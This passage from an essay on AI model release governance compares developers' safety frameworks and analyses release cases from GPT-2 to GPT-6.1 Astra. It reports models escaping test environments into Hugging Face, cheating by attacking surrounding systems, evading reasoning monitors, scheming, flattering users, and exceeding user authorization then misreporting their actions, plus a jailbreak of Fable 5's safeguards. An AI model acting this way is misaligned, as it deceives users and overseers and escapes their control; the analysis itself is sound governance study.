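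Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and they publish their findings. They have 30 days to comment on the report. They may receive it after the executives have made their decision, so their criticism could appear when the model is already in use.

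Google's *Progress Report* (2026) identifies the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, but does not name its members. Google DeepMind's councils mostly advise. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. The AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures and works with an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Gemini 3 before its launch, and Google published a report on why it considered the model safe to release.

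| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, through a Risk Report | Launch Review forum |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Whose approval or veto can matter besides | The board and its safety committee | The board and the trust, if the case rests on rivals' risks | Not named in its framework |
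| Outsiders | Optional | Required in narrow cases or if the trust asks | Outside testers |
| Published reasons | For major releases | Every three to six months, and for big jumps in capability | Reports on major models |

### From threshold to safeguard

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's rules on biological weapons are one example.

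1. **Threshold.** The company describes a level of dangerous ability before any model reaches it. A model is "High" if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make one with laboratory equipment and no human help.
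2. **Evaluation.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. They set in advance the scores that suggest a threshold is near. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
3. **Safeguard.** A High model needs protection against theft and misuse before release, for instance by monitoring users or admitting only vetted ones. A Critical model needs safeguards while the company is still developing it.

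The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions. These options resemble an IRB's three verdicts, except that even with the harshest one, the group suggests how the model could still be released.

A safety framework is a set of rules written in advance, whereas a casuist starts from cases and develops rules from them. Writing the rules first is useful because a company that sets its threshold before it has a model to sell will find it harder to persuade itself that the model is safe enough. People with different moral theories can also accept the same threshold, since nobody on the imaginary board of seven wants to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

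But they may accept the words without agreeing on what the words require. "Meaningful" help and "sufficiently minimized" risk are as vague as the National Commission's "minor increase" over minimal risk. Robert Cooke correctly predicted that review boards would interpret that phrase differently.

The frameworks also contain a form of precedent, though the companies don't use the word. OpenAI does not need a new review if an existing report on safeguards already covers the new model's risks. If it judged a model to be below its High threshold, a smaller model made from that one ordinarily keeps the verdict, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new version gets a full assessment only if its added abilities could materially undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Staff who order a new assessment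 are in effect deciding that the old decision doesn't cover the new version. These precedents save a lot of work, but they mostly settle how dangerous a model is. That is easier to carry over to the next model than a judgment that some benefit was worth a grave risk.

### When a test cannot rule a danger out

Suppose a score below 40 on a test of hacking ability would show that a model is safe, and a new model scores 70. The test doesn't show that the new model is safe, but a high score in an artificial exercise doesn't prove that it could break into a bank either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 guide to how it meets legal requirements, explains that some tests can show only that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, not that it has. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Even under that policy, someone has to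 judge whether the doubt is serious enough to treat the model this way.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which crossing the threshold would have required in some form. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A board member who took OpenAI's approach and one who took Anthropic's could read the same test results and disagree about whether a rule applies, much as the biosecurity board's members disagreed about how much proof of danger they needed.

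When OpenAI reviewed GPT-6 Astra, it had not yet specified the safeguards its own rules required. The company had announced doubts about the model's hacking abilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not done so because it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

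OpenAI had to work out the standard while the model was delayed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Whether this counted as a "halt" depends on whether the new security rules were the missing standard or a temporary substitute for it.

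A clear finding about a model's risk doesn't always settle what the developer must do next. *After Mythos*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classed as High for hacking. Critics argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards that the company had not put in place. ARI suggests that ambiguous wording could let a company put release first.

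### The revisions of 2026

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry standard on its own, reasoning that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

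The argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every company adopts it, none will pause. Anthropic tries to limit this with conditional promises. It will delay while it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their overall safety or wait until it can. But it concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met.

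The new policy also gives judgment a larger role. Earlier versions listed the controls that a future model would need, but Anthropic came to consider this too rigid. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, while acknowledging that developers may have very different views of what makes an argument strong. A board that could previously check whether each control was in place now has to decide whether an argument is good enough, which is closer to what an IRB does.

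Anthropic's difficulties with its threshold for automated research show why it is hard to write the rules first. The threshold is meant to catch AI that dramatically speeds up its own development. In April the company clarified that it meant a doubling of the pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. Someone then raised a case in which AI does much of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. In July Anthropic decided that this case would not count and revised the threshold again. Anthropic used an imagined case to correct a rule, as people do in reflective equilibrium.

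OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would rewrite its safety framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and events had overtaken it. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The main change since then is that OpenAI reviews risk earlier. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major frontier training run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Its November outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research and internal use as well as release. A board that first sees a model when it is ready to launch may therefore be too late to influence some important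 decisions.

Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios notes that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, in their case because someone had mistakenly given them internet access. The incidents and models differed, so this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a comparison of two ethics committees reviewing the same trial. But no shared body existed to judge whether the differences justified opposite responses.

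### What governments can require or stop

Government testing in the United States began as voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute access to major new models before release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework under which companies could offer access for up to 30 days before release.

The government also influenced who could use a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it agreed to the administration's request to limit access to customers the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and did not want it to become the "long-term default". Earlier that month, export controls had forced Anthropic to take two of its top models offline.

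Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call the result an informal licensing regime, with no published criteria and no appeal. An IRB, by contrast, has to explain a rejection. If officials turn down a customer without giving a reason, nobody can tell whether they treat similar customers alike, and the decision can't serve as a precedent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, leaves more of the work to the companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know the standards.

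European and US state laws impose firmer duties but mostly leave the release decision with the company. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

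These laws also cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy. Its Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while its legal framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For each model it covers, OpenAI must also record why it finds the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. A later board could use this record to decide whether a new model is different enough to need a new judgment.

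### Google's outside council of 2019

Google once tried to bring in people with different outlooks. On March 26, 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, computer scientists and a former diplomat, who were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions about its AI. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Others criticized the choice of a drone company's head as a member, and one member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

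The group never considered a case, so the episode does not show that such a group would have disagreed about one. The National Commission included members who were deeply divided over abortion, and they still worked together. But Congress had created the commission by law, so no company could dissolve it in nine days because the company's staff were angry.

The dispute over James's appointment shows that casuistry cannot by itself settle who should sit on a council. The petitioners thought that some views should disqualify a person from advising on technology that could harm the people those views concern. Supporters of the appointment could reply that a council without conservatives would represent only part of the public. People have to settle this before the members can compare cases, and they may disagree about it as deeply as about any moral theory.

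### How release boards differ from medical committees

The companies currently avoid the conflict by choosing board members mostly from their own staff. OpenAI wants "a diversity of perspectives" in its Safety Advisory Group, but for judging evidence about catastrophic risk, which may mean people with different technical expertise rather than different moral theories. Easy agreement within the group would therefore be little evidence that people with different moral theories can agree. US rules require an IRB to have at least one member from outside the institution and bar members from voting on studies in which they have a conflicting interest. An employee who owns stock in an AI company has a financial interest in nearly every release it makes.

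Doctors also share a professional purpose. A surgeon and a hospital chaplain may disagree about a treatment, but both accept that they are there for the patient. Research weakens this agreement because a study may expose a subject to risk for the benefit of others, and the National Commission struggled most with research of that kind. A release board must also weigh risks to some people against benefits to others, but it has no particular patient or subject to consider and only a very broad purpose to appeal to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and a board member could cite that to support releasing a medical model today or holding it back for another year.

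The National Commission could spend months on a single question, while a release board works to a launch date with competitors close behind. OpenAI has written that it now releases models so often that it needs tests that can keep up, with only occasional slower studies. An English ethics committee also works fast, but it can ask for changes and review the proposal again later, usually without a rival hospital gaining from the delay.

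Secrecy makes it harder for boards to learn from one another. The National Commission printed its dissents. OpenAI publishes its own reasoning but has not committed to publishing disagreements within its advisory group. Anthropic shows the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and discloses that it has made redactions, and its outside reviewers may publish their objections. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. But Jonsen wanted paradigm cases to be public so that people could argue over them, and if the deciding facts are redacted, a rival's board cannot follow the decision or explain why its own case is different.

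A hospital can stop a trial that goes wrong, and a company can usually withdraw a model unless it has released the weights. A cautious trial release can therefore limit harm, but it offers less protection against the worst risks. OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or infeasible to remedy, so withdrawing the model afterwards would often be too late.

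## What release decisions could serve as precedents?

Most of the well-documented release decisions that a board could use as precedents come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of them, made between 2019 and 2026, include a staged release, a release the company regretted, a government order and a cancellation. To compare any of these with its own case, a board would have to know what harm the developer feared, what evidence and alternatives the developer had, what it decided and why, and what happened afterwards.

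### GPT-2 (2019)

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI's evidence was mostly the model's writing, including a convincing news story about unicorns in the Andes. The company had no measure of how much the model would help someone trying to deceive people.

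OpenAI could have published the full model's weights, as researchers usually did at the time, or kept them private. Instead, it published a much smaller version, said it wanted time to study the risks, and called the decision an experiment. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. The stages differed in the size of the model, not in who could use it, and OpenAI could not reverse any of them.

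OpenAI justified the last step by comparing it with the one before, which makes its reasoning the most useful part of the case for a casuist. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next-largest version, already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI argued that such a small difference favored release. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although other researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy, so holding back the original protected less than it had in February.

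Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The lack of known harm does not prove them right, because there would also have been little misuse if the delay had worked.

### The GPT-4o update (2025)

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company began withdrawing the update three days later, citing safety concerns.

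Before the launch, OpenAI's only warning was that some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It could have delayed the update to find out what was bothering the testers, but it released it because of the good results.

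Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI admitted it had made the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and users rated the model well.

FXStreet's claim that OpenAI "ignored" its testers is a little unfair, because OpenAI says it heard them but gave more weight to the users. Better reporting channels would therefore not have prevented this mistake, and a later board should instead take expert unease more seriously.

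### Claude Opus 4 (2025)

Anthropic's main concern about Claude Opus 4 was that it could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not think this proved that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but it could not rule that out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

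The company could have released the model with its usual safeguards, waited for a clearer answer, or acted as if the model had crossed the threshold. It chose the third option and, on May 22, 2025, released Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and filters that blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons. It explained that tests take longer to interpret as a model nears a threshold, and that adopting the stricter standard early let it release the model while it kept improving the safeguards.

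Anthropic kept this standard for later Opus models. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence they were necessary. OpenAI had no duty to follow Anthropic, but the two companies handled a similar doubt in the same way within two months.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and judged that the final version had largely lost this tendency.

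### Claude Mythos Preview and the June suspension (2026)

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic feared attacks on the software that runs banks, hospitals and power grids.

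The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It could also have kept the model to itself or released it to everyone with the safeguards it had. It expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. It planned to offer models of this class to the public after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

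On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

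The department's reason is harder to establish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted days later that the government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that if a narrow bypass like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

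Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but its account of the government's concern fits the public explanation. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the safeguards.

The suspension ended in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", though it was unclear what the company had needed to do to satisfy the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company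 also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

### GPT-5.6 Sol (2026)

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the same fear of cyberattacks, but on weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs in two major browsers, along with some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach its "Critical" threshold. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for ways around the safeguards.

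OpenAI wanted to release the model widely, but the government asked it to start with cleared customers. OpenAI could have refused, at least formally, but it agreed, and the preview opened on June 26. The Stack cites a report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. Roytburg and Nolan reported that the list was due to grow the following week. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

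The company gave two reasons for releasing the model gradually, and a later board should consider them separately. First, it limited the initial users because the government had asked it to, and it thought agreeing was the quickest way to a wider release. Second, it wrote that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for a phased release. A board that accepted the second reason would start with a small group of users even if the government had not asked.

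The June announcement dealt mainly with people who might misuse Sol, and much less with what the model might do without a malicious user. Tests in August revealed this second danger. OpenAI gave Sol very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, OpenAI reported in September.

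### GPT-6 Astra (2026)

By the time OpenAI reviewed GPT-6 Astra, it was worried both that attackers might use the model to break into well-protected systems and that the model might break into them itself while pursuing an ordinary goal. The second could happen as soon as staff began running the model, so OpenAI could not wait until launch to act. It therefore announced the pause in some internal work on August 7, a few days after tests had first suggested a possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model's development because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for the same reason, but had not announced a slowdown in developing it.

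Further tests, led by experts, removed the doubt when Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations on September 3 and, Axios reported, planned to release it to paying customers within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI could instead have kept the model internal or given it only to vetted users.

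OpenAI's reason was that the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In the exercises where Sol had often tried to cheat, Astra never did. OpenAI also added automatic monitors that can stop the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorized. According to OpenAI, similar monitoring during training and testing added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

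One result counted against release. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The company released the model anyway, pointing out that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

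### GPT-6.1 Astra (2026)

Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra scored below its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized, which OpenAI had praised the predecessor for doing. The other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. The fear was that an assistant would take steps nobody approved and then mislead the user about them. Such a failure is more serious when the model can open a person's files or spend their money.

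The new model also had an advantage: it had become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI could have released it with tighter monitoring, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, or kept training it. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems said the company had to balance persistence against unauthorized behavior.

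The circumstances may have made the decision easier. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions. The cancellation became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The stated reason may still be true, but a board should be careful about assuming that the two test results would have been enough in other circumstances.

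Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Ray and other reporters called it a cancellation. Both descriptions are partly true, since OpenAI did not release version 6.1 as planned but soon released another Astra model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes an evaluation of deception, on November 17, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* it describes the new Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects.

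### Arranging the decisions in a series

Jonsen's method begins by sorting cases into kinds. In five of the seven, the developer mainly feared that people would use the model to harm others. In the other two, the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem was how the model treated its users. GPT-6 Astra belongs partly with these two, because OpenAI also feared what the model might do by itself.

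The table lists the misuse cases from the least to the most restricted outcome, then the two cases about the model's own behavior.

| Model | Against a general release | In favor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Convincing fake text; no way to recall it | Little gain over the version already public | Full release after nine months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Possible help with biological weapons | Stricter safeguards were ready | Public release with those safeguards |
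| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability; harder to monitor | Stronger safeguards; better behavior than Sol | Public release, with advanced hacking restricted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong hacking ability; government request | Below the Critical threshold; tested safeguards | Approved customers first |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exceptional hacking ability; safeguards not ready | Defenders could use it to fix flaws | Selected partners only |
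| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease | Good test results; users liked it | Release, then withdrawal |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less honest and less obedient to limits than its predecessor | More persistent in finishing tasks | No release |

In the misuse cases, the more dangerous model did not always get the more restricted release. Sol was less dangerous than GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's own measure, but because of the government's request, it began with a much more restricted group of users. A board that considered only the models would expect Sol to have had the less restricted release.

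The June order against Fable 5 does not belong in the table, although it was the most drastic intervention. A casuist can classify a decision only by knowing which features of the case led to it, and the Commerce Department did not name them. A later board can safely conclude from the order only that a government may force a company to withdraw a model within hours.

### Which cases come closest to a paradigm?

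The GPT-4o update comes close to a paradigm case of a mistaken release because OpenAI itself condemned the decision within a week. It is less useful as a guide to catastrophic risk because the harm was limited and the company could withdraw the update quickly.

The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a paradigm case of a justified refusal to release. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes several British academics who welcomed the decision but disagreed about its wider lesson. Fazl Barez of Oxford saw momentum for a coordinated slowdown. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield said that slowing down wasn't the point and that governments needed to write clear rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it odd that anyone would debate the matter. This is a small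 example of agreement on a case, but a few academics who answered a press office's questions can't represent everyone with a stake in the decision.

The agreement is easier to understand because users lost little. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and withheld only an improvement to it. The decision would have been much harder if GPT-6.1 had been the first model able to diagnose a common cancer. Like other clear cases, it is therefore little help in deciding harder ones.

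GPT-2 is the most famous of the seven, but people still disagree about whether it was dangerous enough to justify the delay. Opus 4 is a better example of reasonable caution. Anthropic's safeguards barely affected most users, so even people who doubted the danger had little reason to object.

The reason model shows how far one of these cases could control another. Suppose a board accepts OpenAI's later view that the GPT-4o update should not have been released. The reason against release was that people who knew the model well had noticed something wrong with its behavior. This outweighed good test results, users' approval and the ability to withdraw the update. With GPT-6.1, the evidence of bad behavior was stronger because it came from tests designed to detect it. But GPT-6.1 was better at completing long tasks, which was not among the factors outweighed in the GPT-4o case. The board could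 therefore distinguish that case and release GPT-6.1 without contradicting itself. OpenAI extended the precedent when it refused to release GPT-6.1, because it treated this kind of bad behavior as outweighing an improvement in the model's work.

### Which factors recur?

The most common factor is how much a model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI used it to justify releasing the full GPT-2, whose text was barely more credible than text from the version already public. Anthropic used it to defend Fable 5, because weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. The same factor counted against a general release of Mythos Preview, since Anthropic thought no public model had comparable abilities.

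Safeguards mattered almost as much. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April but released Fable 5, a model of the same class, two months later. The main change was that it had built safeguards it trusted. OpenAI likewise delayed Astra while it strengthened its safeguards, then cited them as the reason for releasing the model.

Developers who mentioned uncertainty always treated it as a reason for caution, but they were not equally cautious. They applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, chose a phased release for Sol and paused some of the work on Astra. A board could record "we cannot rule the danger out" as a factor, but it would also need to say how bad the danger would be.

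Developers could withdraw the model in every case except GPT-2. This ability limited the damage from the GPT-4o update, and the government relied on it in June. But no developer in this series cited it as the main reason to release a model, so the cases give little guidance on how much weight it deserves. They are also a poor guide to open weights, because the only example is GPT-2, a 2019 model whose feared harms were mostly spam and fake news. A board could easily distinguish it from any model that gives serious help with biological weapons.

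After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a shared list of factors for one narrow problem. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is working on a scale for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four features:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available.
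- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it makes possible.
- **Ease of use:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find it.

The scale improves on a simple list of factors because it grades each feature by degree. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on capability gain and breadth. If the government had used a similar scale, it could have published the scores without revealing the technique, and other companies could have compared jailbreaks of their own models against those scores. Someone would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw its model.

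### Similar cases with different outcomes

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released its model right away with stricter safeguards, while OpenAI paused some of its work. A board can distinguish the two cases fairly easily because Anthropic had the necessary safeguards ready and OpenAI did not. OpenAI also feared what Astra might do during development, which filtering the public's questions would not prevent.

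Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are harder to tell apart. Both could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them largely unaided, but OpenAI released Astra to its paying customers, whereas only selected partners got Mythos Preview. Different safeguards again explain much of the difference in access. Astra's public version refused most dangerous requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for testers. This makes Fable 5, which Anthropic had also released to the public, a closer match for Astra than Mythos Preview is. By September, defenders had also had five more months to fix their software, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for releasing Astra.

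The June order raises a harder comparison. If other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, treating like cases alike would seem to mean suspending all of them or none. The government could answer that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might be the first step toward the abilities of Mythos 5, while bypassing a weaker model's safeguards would expose only that model's abilities. That would be a reasonable distinction, even if the first bypass of Fable 5 exposed nothing dangerous. Anthropic would reply that jailbreaks are often narrow and that no tester had found one that unlocked a wide range of abilities. But a later board can only guess that the government distinguished the models in this way.

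OpenAI produced GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month, and both did worse than their predecessor on something related to safety. It released GPT-6 although the model was better at hiding its reasoning, and withheld GPT-6.1 because it more often exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. One difference is that GPT-6 hid things mainly when testers told it to, while GPT-6.1's bad behavior did not depend on such an instruction, as far as the public accounts show. Another is that GPT-6 had improved in most other respects. Both differences seem relevant, but if a future model behaved well overall and sometimes hid its reasoning without being told to, the first would count against releasing it and the second in favor.

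By comparing GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, OpenAI may have withheld a model that was better at staying within limits than Sol, which it had released in June. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard, so GPT-6.1 could have done worse than GPT-6 and still better than Sol. Withholding it could be justified, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But the standard would then rise with a model's abilities, and a board would need to know this before applying the precedent to a smaller model.

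### Are the published reasons full enough to follow?

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is the fullest of the seven. The company reports results for and against release and explains why it gave less weight to the fall in monitorability, but it does not say how large a fall would have stopped the launch. Anthropic's account of Opus 4 is also fairly complete. It covers what the company measured, what it could not conclude and what it did about the doubt. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is valuable because it records a decision that the company later reversed, along with the evidence that had misled it.

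Anthropic explained the danger of Mythos Preview and its plan in detail, but said less about why some organizations qualified for early access and others did not. A board could use the decision to restrict the model as a precedent, but would get little help in choosing partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page now describes three tiers of access for security professionals who apply and qualify, which gives later applicants more guidance.

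The government's decisions are the hardest to use as precedents. Just Security observed that without a public explanation, nobody could tell why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected the order was related to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Similarly, OpenAI described what the government asked it to do about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not what evidence, if any, the government had about the model. Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy in both cases.

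The record is also thin for GPT-6.1 Astra, the best example of a refusal. OpenAI named the two areas in which the model had got worse, but Barez noted the next day that the company had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorization". Baronchelli added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Statements to journalists identified the factors but not the size of the decline or the threshold for release. Suppose the imaginary board of seven learns that its own model is two percentage points worse than its predecessor at reporting what it has done. The members can infer from OpenAI's decision that such a decline can be enough to stop a release, but not whether two points would have been enough.

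## Where would a board with divided values agree about a release, and where would it split?

Published accounts of release decisions mostly give the company's own reasons, so they rarely show how people with different priorities would argue over the same model. A thought experiment can help here. Imagine a board of five who all accept the same test results but care most about different things:

- An engineer wants above all to prevent a catastrophe that kills vast numbers of people.
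- A lawyer gives priority to individual rights, including the right not to bear a grave risk without agreeing to it.
- A librarian wants knowledge and technology to be open to everyone.
- A retired general puts national security first.
- A social worker cares most about harms that are already happening, such as fraud and attacks on hospitals.

### Why all five could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done. Each member of a divided board could support that decision for a different reason.

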